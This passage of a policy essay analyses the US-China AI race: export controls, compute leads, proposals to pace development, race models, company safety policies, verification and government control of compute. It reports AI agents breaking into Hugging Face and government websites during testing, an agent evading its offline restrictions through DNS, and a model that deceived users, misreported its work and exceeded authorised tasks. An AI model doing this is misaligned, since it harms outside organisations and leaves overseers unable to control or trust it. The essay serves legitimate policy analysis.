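The export controls have had gaps from the start. Heim writes in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that mistakes in the 2022 rules let Nvidia sell China slightly modified chips, which benefited DeepSeek. Heim also notes that TSMC made about three million dies, the pieces of silicon at the centre of chips, for Huawei through another Chinese company. Heim puts their computing power at about a million H100s, which is more than Epoch AI's middle estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025. Chinese companies can also legally rent American chips in Southeast Asia, which NDTV considers a harder gap to close.

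Washington has also deliberately loosened the controls, with President Trump willing to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not the newest. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of compute when training frontier models. The effect so far may be small, because Beijing has avoided the H200 to develop its own industry.

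The Cipher Brief argues that the controls are losing their effect, since the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed despite them. The controls may be doing less to hold back China's models, because copying a technique requires few chips, but they could still be limiting how much compute China has. Tightening them risks retaliation from China, which supplies many of the components that American data centres depend on.

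### Slowing research while continuing to build

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, makes the most detailed case that America could slow down without unacceptable harm to its national security. Parrack assumes that slowing down would be good for safety. The government might, for example, cap the compute that companies use for research while letting them keep building data centres and running AI for users. Parrack thinks the risk to national security would be acceptable because America's main advantage is a lead of several years in compute rather than a few months in research.

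Parrack puts the national advantage in compute at nine to one, while Epoch AI's latest figures for each country's share of compute imply about seven to one. IFP's figure of 16 to one covers only the top labs. The estimates differ in what they count, and smuggling makes all of them uncertain.

A single leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, in Parrack's estimate. Nor does 3.5 times the compute make research 3.5 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack's figure is about 1.9 times, at equal capability. Taking a square root gives the same result:

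3.5^0.5 ≈ 1.9

Under this rule, a lab needs four times as much compute to double its research speed. The American lab would be about 1.5 times as fast if the exponent were 0.3, and 2.4 times as fast if it were 0.7.

The American lab could give up some of this speed. If it cut its research compute by more than two-thirds, to match its Chinese rival's, it would still progress as fast as the rival. If it used twice as much as the rival, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would grow. It could use the remaining compute for safety work, security or customers.

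Parrack then considers the compute left for running AI. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research:

- United States: 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 units left
- China: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 units left
- Ratio: 8.5 ÷ 0.5 = 17 to 1

The two countries would do research at about the same speed, but America could run 17 times as much AI in its economy and armed forces.

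This calculation treats American research as a single project. If four American companies each spent half a unit on research, seven units would be left and the ratio would be 14 to one. With a single project but a starting ratio of seven to one instead of nine to one, it would be 13 to one, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. A bigger weakness is that the government doesn't own these chips. Companies use them to serve customers, many of whom are abroad, and might be slow to switch them to national defence.

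Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow companies much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might prevent some of these delays. It would also give companies time to protect their models against theft. Both points are plausible, though nobody has measured how many failures a slower pace would have prevented.

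Parrack considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies stayed divided. If the United States has nine units of compute to China's one, five American companies with equal shares would have 1.8 units each. Any of them could match a Chinese project of half a unit with 28% of its own compute. But if China put its entire unit into one project, each American company would need 56% to match it, leaving much less for customers. So far the Chinese government has not tried to centralise compute on this scale. If it did, Washington could raise the cap or let American companies work together.

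The second objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. Suppose China tripled its compute to three units while America stayed at nine. If each side used 1.5 units for research, America would have five times as much left as China and remain well ahead. A lead of only two to one would leave little margin for error. A government that plans to slow down therefore has a strong reason to enforce its chip controls first, as Amodei wants.

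The third is that the United States might fall behind by accident, perhaps because Chinese companies had kept their best models secret, but it could then return to full speed. A lab that worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival would close a three-month gap in a little over three months. However, the 1.9 figure is based on both sides having equally capable models. If AI were already doing most of the research, the side with the better model would work faster, and extra chips might not be enough for the other side to catch up.

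### Holding back finished models

A government could instead make companies test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk argues that this would probably preserve the American lead. If American labs held their models back for another six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from them.

At first, though, the delay would make American products less competitive. With a seven-month lead and an extra six-month delay, the American models on sale might be only about a month ahead of the Chinese ones until China began to run short of new models to copy. The delay also protects the lead only if companies keep the unreleased models secret, because a Chinese spy who stole one would get it months before American customers did.

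### Stopping construction

A halt to building data centres affects the compute lead more directly than either of these measures, because American compute stops growing while China's keeps growing. If the lead starts at nine to one and China's stock of compute multiplies by *g* each year, China catches up after ln 9 ÷ ln *g* years. The table shows two illustrative cases.

| Yearly growth of China's compute | American lead after one year | After two years | Time to parity |
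|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3.6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 2.4 years |
| 1.5 times | 6 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 5.4 years |

The faster rate is plausible if China can keep buying, renting or smuggling foreign chips. The slower rate is closer to what might happen if China had to rely on Huawei's much smaller output. The Sanders bill would combine its moratorium with a ban on exporting AI chips, so its effect might be nearer the slower case if the ban worked. If American operators also could not replace worn-out chips and lost 10% of their compute each year, the two countries would reach parity in the slower case after 4.3 years instead of 5.4.

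A country that loses its lead in compute doesn't immediately lose its lead in model capability. IFP's estimate that 16 times the compute is worth 13 months implies that each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. By that rough rule, a one-year freeze would shorten America's lead by about two months in the slower case and about four in the faster one. A two-year freeze in the faster case would shorten it by nearly nine months, more than most estimates of the whole lead. These figures may be somewhat too high, because China benefits from following American models and would benefit less if they improved more slowly.

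A short freeze would therefore probably not put China ahead. An open-ended one eventually would, unless China stopped building too or could not get enough chips. The second and third premises are stronger against an open-ended construction freeze than against any other unilateral limit under discussion.

### The cost of ordinary safety rules

The premises are weakest when applied to the safety laws that American states have passed. Laws such as California's SB 53 make the biggest AI companies publish safety policies and report dangerous incidents. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander estimated the cost of these laws together with proposals to make companies test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks.

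He estimated that two nonprofit groups that did similar testing had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for a company. He expected training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, a thousand times as much. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to perhaps 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for outside audits and technology that tracks where chips are. If America could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, the combined 2% cost would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

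Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years of progress. On that scale, a 2% increase in costs would cause a delay of three to six days. If the rules added 20%, ten times his estimate, the delay would be one to two months, which would matter more but still leave most of the lead.

His estimate doesn't apply to every rule that people call a safety rule. A mandatory 90-day wait delays a company by up to 90 days, however much money it has. Alexander also thinks laws on how businesses use AI could do more harm than rules for frontier developers, because such laws might discourage schools, hospitals and small companies from adopting AI. He gives Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example. Since China hopes to win through adoption, these laws may affect the competition more than a safety test in California does.

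Chip sales matter far more on the same scale. Alexander cites IFP's projection that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. A plan to let China buy advanced American chips directly would have cut the ratio to about two. He criticises David Sacks for citing the race with China to oppose safety rules while working to weaken export controls. According to 80,000 Hours, Sacks has said that America is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". If that is right, chip sales to China are a much greater concern than a safety test.

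### Whether China would slow down too

The estimates so far assume that China would not limit itself. Its choice depends partly on what each government wants most. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. The table ranks each country's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the American result first.

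| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

America prefers to race whatever China does, to win if China holds back and to avoid losing if China races. In this situation, a promise to hold back can't be relied on unless someone can punish whoever breaks it.

In a stag hunt, both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted to chase a hare alone.

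| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here America wants to hold back if it expects China to do the same, and to race only if it expects China to race. The obstacle to cooperation is distrust, which better information can reduce.

The worse it would be to fall behind, the more trust is needed to hold back. If the numbers in the table measure real gains and losses, America should hold back when it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. If holding back alone scored −3 instead of 1, that likelihood would have to be above 83%.

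Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. They start from the beliefs that usually justify racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a state that saw its rival about to win might attack first. Developers who rushed would also be more likely to lose control of the system, which would be a disaster for the winner too. A government that did control it would hold so much power that its own democracy might not survive. A state that understood these dangers would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race.

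Their argument applies only to superintelligence. A better coding model or a faster way to translate intercepted messages brings an advantage without much risk of catastrophe, so competition over those looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. Even for superintelligence, the argument holds only if both governments believe in the danger. Trump has called it a hoax, and a president who means that would see winning as the best outcome. Chinese leaders who doubt that superintelligence is near might see little reason to give up anything to prevent it.

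China's public reaction to Amodei was hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese side called his appeal a "Cold War playbook". The state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". That reaction is unsurprising, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while Washington denies it chips and tries to keep the American lead as large as possible. To Beijing, this could look like a request to accept permanent second place.

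Amodei's defenders can reply that China will negotiate seriously only when it is clearly behind. According to Noahpinion, China would be much more likely to cooperate if American capabilities were "comfortably ahead". Anthropic likewise expects the best chance of engaging China on safety to come if America has defended its compute advantage. A government that expects to lose a race has more reason to want it stopped, but also more reason to suspect that the leader will use an agreement to keep it behind. Neither Noahpinion nor Anthropic gives an example of a larger AI lead producing cooperation.

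Others think the third premise is wrong. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the idea that China would race ahead if America slowed down one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. China's interest in spreading AI through its economy gives his view some support. But several Chinese companies want to build AGI, and the Chinese government has not offered to stop them.

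There has been some cooperation. In September 2026 the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not limit AI development, but it would let each side warn the other when a system went wrong, and officials who use it might learn how far they can trust each other.

To find out whether China would reciprocate, Lifland suggests that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. A pause of a few months would give up part of the lead but, on most estimates of the gap, not all of it, and it would be a more convincing signal than a speech. Deciding when the talks had failed would be difficult, since China could gain by prolonging them.

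### Whether anyone could check

An agreement would be much safer if each side could catch the other cheating early. America does not need perfect inspections if it has a lead. If it were seven months ahead, it could take two months to discover a violation and still respond before China caught up, though a year would be too long.

A construction freeze is the easiest of these limits to check, because large data centres are hard to hide. Everyone can see whether a model's release has been delayed, but a government could secretly use the model before it goes on sale.

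A cap on training is harder to verify, because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the snapshots from a sample of chips matched those records. Governments would also track where the chips went, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

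Inspectors can learn a lot from a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. An inspector who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 10,000 (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). Inspectors would still have to recognise evidence of the run, and today's chips were not designed to record it. Either government might also fear that inspectors would steal its models or learn about military work.

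Undeclared chips are a worse problem. Epoch AI's highest and lowest estimates of the compute smuggled into China differ by as much as 13 clusters of 100,000 H100s. An agreement on training would have to start with a much better count, and China would have to admit to chips it obtained illegally. Location tracking on new chips would help with future shipments but not with chips already in China.

Limits on using AI to improve AI are probably the hardest to verify, because companies can use the same chips and many of the same programs for forbidden research, permitted safety work or ordinary business. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check compliance with such a rule inside an American company, because they could talk to engineers and see how the company used its models. China would have to let foreigners or a trusted third party do the same at DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the United States would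 have to accept Chinese-approved inspectors at Anthropic, but neither seems likely soon.

Governments can start preparing without agreeing to slow down. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, but they argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that without preparation now, their preferred form of pacing will be impossible when it is needed. With better verification, opponents of a treaty could also base their arguments on something firmer than guesses about China's intentions.

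## Whether a lead leads to safer development

Some people want their country to lead in AI because they think a lead would make development safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead leaves time to make AI systems safe, and Anthropic made a similar case in May 2026. Anthropic warned that in a close race, American and Chinese companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

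The argument holds only if a lead gives the developer time it can lose without falling behind, and the developer uses that time for safety. A developer with that time could easily use it to serve customers or extend its lead instead.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

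A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the second team overtake it. To draw level, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, and winning that way would be worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to compete once these are equal:

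*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* = Δ/*e*

Safety can't exceed 1, so a leader whose Δ is at least as large as *e* takes every precaution.

A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of the advantage a team would gain by abandoning all its precautions. With that lead, if *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If *e* is 1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

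A longer lead and less enmity therefore both improve safety. Starting from a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a government could raise safety from 0.4 to 0.8 by doubling the lead or by halving the enmity. If lengthening the lead to 0.3 also raised enmity to 0.75, safety would stay at 0.4. Tighter export controls could plausibly both lengthen the lead and raise enmity.

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, but a rough conversion shows what they depend on. Most estimates put the United States about seven months ahead of China in model capability. How much those months could improve safety depends on how long full precautions would take.

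| Time a developer would save by skipping all precautions | Seven-month lead as Δ | Leader's safety if *e* = 0.5 | Leader's safety if *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 years | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 5 years | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

If Eli Lifland is right that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, the bottom row applies, and the present lead helps very little. For people who consider a Chinese victory catastrophic, the right-hand column also applies, and any given lead helps least there.

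Armstrong and colleagues don't test whether a leader would choose safety, because the leader in their model has no other use for its advantage. It gains no more from winning by a wide margin than from winning narrowly. A real company can use spare months to win customers or train its next model.

The relevant gap is also between the top two teams, whichever countries they are in. For much of 2026 both were American. OpenAI roughly matched Mythos Preview at hacking within a month, so Anthropic led its nearest competitor by a few weeks, however far behind China was. More competitors narrow the gap and raise the risk. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *e* is 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, and the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

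American companies presumably mind losing to one another less than losing to China, which should make them somewhat more careful. But a national lead gives the leading company time only if something stops the next American company from overtaking it. That could be an agreement between the companies or a law that applies to all of them, and either would be a limit on AI.

With two teams and the same assumptions, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and 67% if both know everything. Teams that learn they are close in capability cut their precautions to win. Governments can hardly stop companies from learning about each other's products, but the result is a reason for inspectors to report whether a developer is keeping to its safety rules without revealing how good its unreleased models are.

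### When the country behind gambles

In Armstrong's race, the second team's willingness to cut corners limits how safe the leader can be, but the second team never wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, allows for a more dangerous second-place competitor. It models states that may deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer, and assumes that a disaster would also harm their rivals.

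If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. A lead then reduces the danger, as supporters of a lead expect. But if the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

A calculation with Armstrong's payoffs shows why both conditions matter. The laggard values winning at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe win by the leader at 1 − *e*. Suppose the leader will win safely if the laggard waits. If the laggard rushes, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing anyway. Rushing is worth 0.3 + 0.5(1 − *e*), which is better than waiting when *e* is above 0.4. If the laggard is so far behind that rushing gives it only a 5% chance of winning, with the same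 risk of disaster, rushing is better only when *e* is above 0.8.

This is awkward for Anthropic because it describes the Chinese government as highly motivated, repressive at home and only months behind, and a lead is least reassuring in conditions close to those. Anthropic can answer that it wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, which might leave China too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile. That answer is coherent, but nobody knows how long the lead would need to be. Extending it from seven months to ten could make China more desperate while leaving it close enough to catch up.

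Anthropic also expects a large American lead to make China more willing to discuss safety. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, give a reason to doubt this. They study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

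Safety research can also lead developers to take more risk. Stafford and colleagues find that this can happen when rivals are holding back from the riskiest technologies and research makes those technologies safer. The added risk can cancel some of the benefit or even outweigh it. For example, a company's monitoring system might halve the chance that any one AI agent escapes its test environment. If the company then felt safe enough to run four times as many agents, it should expect twice as many escapes.

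### How the leading companies have spent their time

OpenAI provided the clearest case of a company choosing caution. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool.

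Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had made progress against "model laziness", the tendency to make less effort when a task gets hard. A more persistent model is more useful but also more likely to carry on when it should stop and ask.

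Cancelling a launch is expensive, so this is good evidence that a company can put safety first. But OpenAI had no clear lead over Anthropic, so the decision does little to show that a lead makes companies do so. OpenAI also had other reasons to cancel, since it was under scrutiny for its models' earlier misbehaviour and a product that misreports its own work is hard to sell. It had already released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, despite rating its hacking ability "critical". The UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on.

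OpenAI had already slowed down once. On August 7 it said it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the steps. For two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold and kept many other experiments offline until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

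Two weeks is about 7% of a seven-month lead. The run on hold may have been delayed longer, but OpenAI did not say how long the hold would last. The company also estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Under Parrack's rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute, a lab that needed 20% more compute for everything would work about 9% more slowly, losing around a month a year. A developer therefore does not need a large lead to take this kind of precaution.

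Anthropic held back in another way when it restricted access to Mythos Preview in April. But limiting a model's release doesn't stop a company from training more models, and Mythos 5 followed two months later. The restriction protected the public from people who might misuse the model, but it didn't help Anthropic control its own agents during testing.

The safety value of extra time also depends on when a company uses it. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that period could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. He thinks studying them for dangerous behaviour would have revealed little, and that today's models are far more informative. If he is right, an early lead helps with safety only if the country still has it when dangerous abilities appear.

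### Promises that depend on competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, published on February 24.

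Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes the reasoning in Anthropic's policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

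The change was smaller than some headlines suggested. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the company did not weaken any protection already in place. Anthropic turned some future measures, such as security at RAND's level 4, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to match a competitor's protections if they worked better and cost about the same, so competition can strengthen the policy too. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

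OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with highly dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it. OpenAI has since said that it will update the framework.

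Both policies support the claim that close competition makes caution harder, since the companies say so. To support the whole argument for a lead, a policy would also have to make a company more careful when it is ahead. OpenAI's clause allows it to reduce safeguards when a competitor behaves badly but does not require it to strengthen them when its lead grows.

Anthropic acted better in 2026 than this might suggest. Six weeks before announcing Mythos Preview, when it was about to take the lead, it gave up its promise to pause, yet it still restricted the model. But an outsider deciding whether to help American companies get further ahead would have to rely on those companies' goodwill when the time came.

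### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were looking for a way past a common hacking test. METR, an independent evaluator, found that roughly 700 agents attacked the company over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

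OpenAI at first treated this mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company used only internally, so a limit on public release would not have prevented it. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet.

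A month earlier, on June 18, an OpenAI model under evaluation had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website for reporting healthcare statistics, according to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*. The model does not seem to have exposed personal information. Australia's prime minister described the incident publicly only in September, and by September 25 OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations that its models might have affected.

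The American government cases were milder. AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that the models read public information from the Census Bureau and two Securities and Exchange Commission sites. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a crude hack on a Department of Education site, but the attempt failed.

Anthropic also disclosed three incidents, found in a review of 141,006 test runs, in which its AI model, Claude, gained access to the live systems of outside organisations. Claude's task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. Anthropic says the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left it connected. That is about one incident for every 47,000 runs, a low rate for an activity that companies repeat on an enormous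 scale. Anthropic has given METR wide access to investigate. Metz and colleagues also mention hacks by models from Google DeepMind and Meta.

All four companies are American, and at the time the United States was about half a year ahead of China. None of them needed a longer lead to disconnect a test from the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that before the Hugging Face accident it did not monitor all the runs in which its models used tools. The accident led it to extend the monitoring and pause training, although it had had time for such safety work before.

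These companies probably cut corners partly because they were racing each other, as Armstrong's model predicts for teams that are close together. But that means America's lead over China was not giving them time to be more careful. More American data centres would give the same competitors more compute to race with, whereas a rule on isolating tests would apply to all of them at once.

Another reply, and a fair one, is that whoever has the most capable agents will have the first serious escapes, so these incidents don't show that American developers are more careless than others. A leader's accidents can also warn everyone else, if the leader reports them. Amodei has urged every frontier company to behave as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

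The new safeguards have worked in part. On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to be offline, bypassed its restrictions through a flaw in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. The delay exceeded that standard, though it was much shorter than an attack lasting six days. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

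### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

A country's lead might still make development safer if its rival would develop AI less safely. Anthropic argues this about China. It says that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI labs published any safety test results in 2025, and that none published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a test by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, that used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

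Anthropic competes with these labs and wants Washington to restrict them, so it has a reason to choose unflattering figures. It gives no matching count of American labs that publish safety results. A lab can also test its models without publishing anything, though outsiders then have to take its word. The 94% figure comes from one technique used on one model, which is more than a year old. CAISI is independent of Anthropic but belongs to a government that sees China as its main rival in AI.

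Newer tests have had similar results. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was much less likely than American frontier models to refuse requests about such weapons. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also had weak safeguards, though that result again came from Anthropic's own testing. The gap in refusals is therefore probably real, but its current size is uncertain.

Part of the gap reflects how companies release their models. A high refusal rate offers little lasting protection once the weights are public, and this is equally true of open-weight models from American companies. A buyer or regulator worried about misuse should ask whether the weights are public before asking where the developer is based.

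Refusal rates also measure only one kind of safety, which is how a model responds when a person asks for something harmful. In the Hugging Face case nobody had asked the agents to attack the company, so a test of refusals would not have revealed the problem. Nobody has published a comparison of how well American and Chinese labs contain their own agents. A lab that discloses little about its testing would probably not disclose an escape either, so the absence of Chinese reports does not show that there have been no escapes. A Chinese official could use Anthropic's argument in reverse, citing Hugging Face and the Australian website.

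Even if Chinese developers are less careful, an American lead only postpones their models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has weak safeguards, about five months after Mythos Preview. American labs could help make the Chinese models themselves safer by sharing their testing and monitoring methods, which would reduce the American lead only slightly. Stafford and colleagues warn that safety improvements can encourage rivals to deploy systems they were holding back. That danger is smaller for a company such as Z.ai, which already publishes the weights of models this capable.

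## Whether hosting compute helps a state control AI

American developers have not reliably used their lead to be careful, but domestic compute could improve safety more directly. A government can inspect a data centre on its territory, attach conditions to the centre's licence or cut off the power. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, therefore expect states that host AI compute to find it easier than other states to impose rules on AI.

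According to Sastry and colleagues, a government with power over compute can find out who is building what, steer chips towards projects it favours and enforce prohibitions. They disagree among themselves about which methods are desirable, and some methods still need basic research.

### Reporting, customer checks, conditions and shutdown

The mildest control is a duty to report large training runs. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report any run above 10^26 operations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, a cluster of 100,000 would reach that threshold in about 29 days:

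10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds

If the chips that trained South Korea's A.X K1 worked at the same rate, its main run reached only about 4% of the threshold.

The government also needs a way to check the reports. When a developer rents chips, the cloud company knows how many the developer used and for how long, which is enough to work out the maximum size of the run. A developer with its own data centre keeps the only detailed records, though its electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing it did.

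A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better algorithms keep halving the necessary compute every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take an eighth of that in two years, and its developer won't have to report it. Regulators can lower the threshold, but then it covers more harmless projects. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale compute and reviewing the controls periodically.

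Cloud companies can also check who their customers are, as banks do. This is harder when customers rent through intermediaries, because a provider that checks only the name on the contract would miss the real user. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a rule that the Commerce Department issued on November 16 because Chinese developers were renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries. A week later, Commerce put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply such chips to China, on a trade blacklist with six other companies. Companies also need to collect this information about customers before an emergency. In June, Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it had to cut off everyone.

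Conditions on use are harder to enforce, because a cloud company can see how long chips run but usually not what they compute. Sastry and colleagues discuss monitoring that would protect customers' privacy, but a badly designed system could expose personal data and trade secrets. A government can instead require developers to pass tests before using or releasing a model. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own blueprint for federal rules relies on evaluation and audit methods that do not yet exist. Inspectors would lack these methods even if they had the right to enter every building.

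Shutting down a data centre requires no new technology, but shutting down a model with copies running in a dozen countries requires the developer's help. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would make developers keep a working way to stop their systems. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

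The bill has a large gap, however, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so it might not cover a new model unless regulators treated that model as a version of an older one.

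### A limit needs something to limit

The table applies the categories used by Lehdonvirta and colleagues to these controls.

| AI compute in the country's public clouds | What the government could control through data centres |
|---|---|
| Suitable for training ("Compute North") | It could demand notice of a training run, delay it or cap its size, and set conditions on finished models |
| Mainly suitable for inference ("Compute South") | It could set conditions on models running locally or stop them, but could not affect how developers trained them |
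| None ("Compute Desert") | Very little, so it would have to rely on laws about sale and use |

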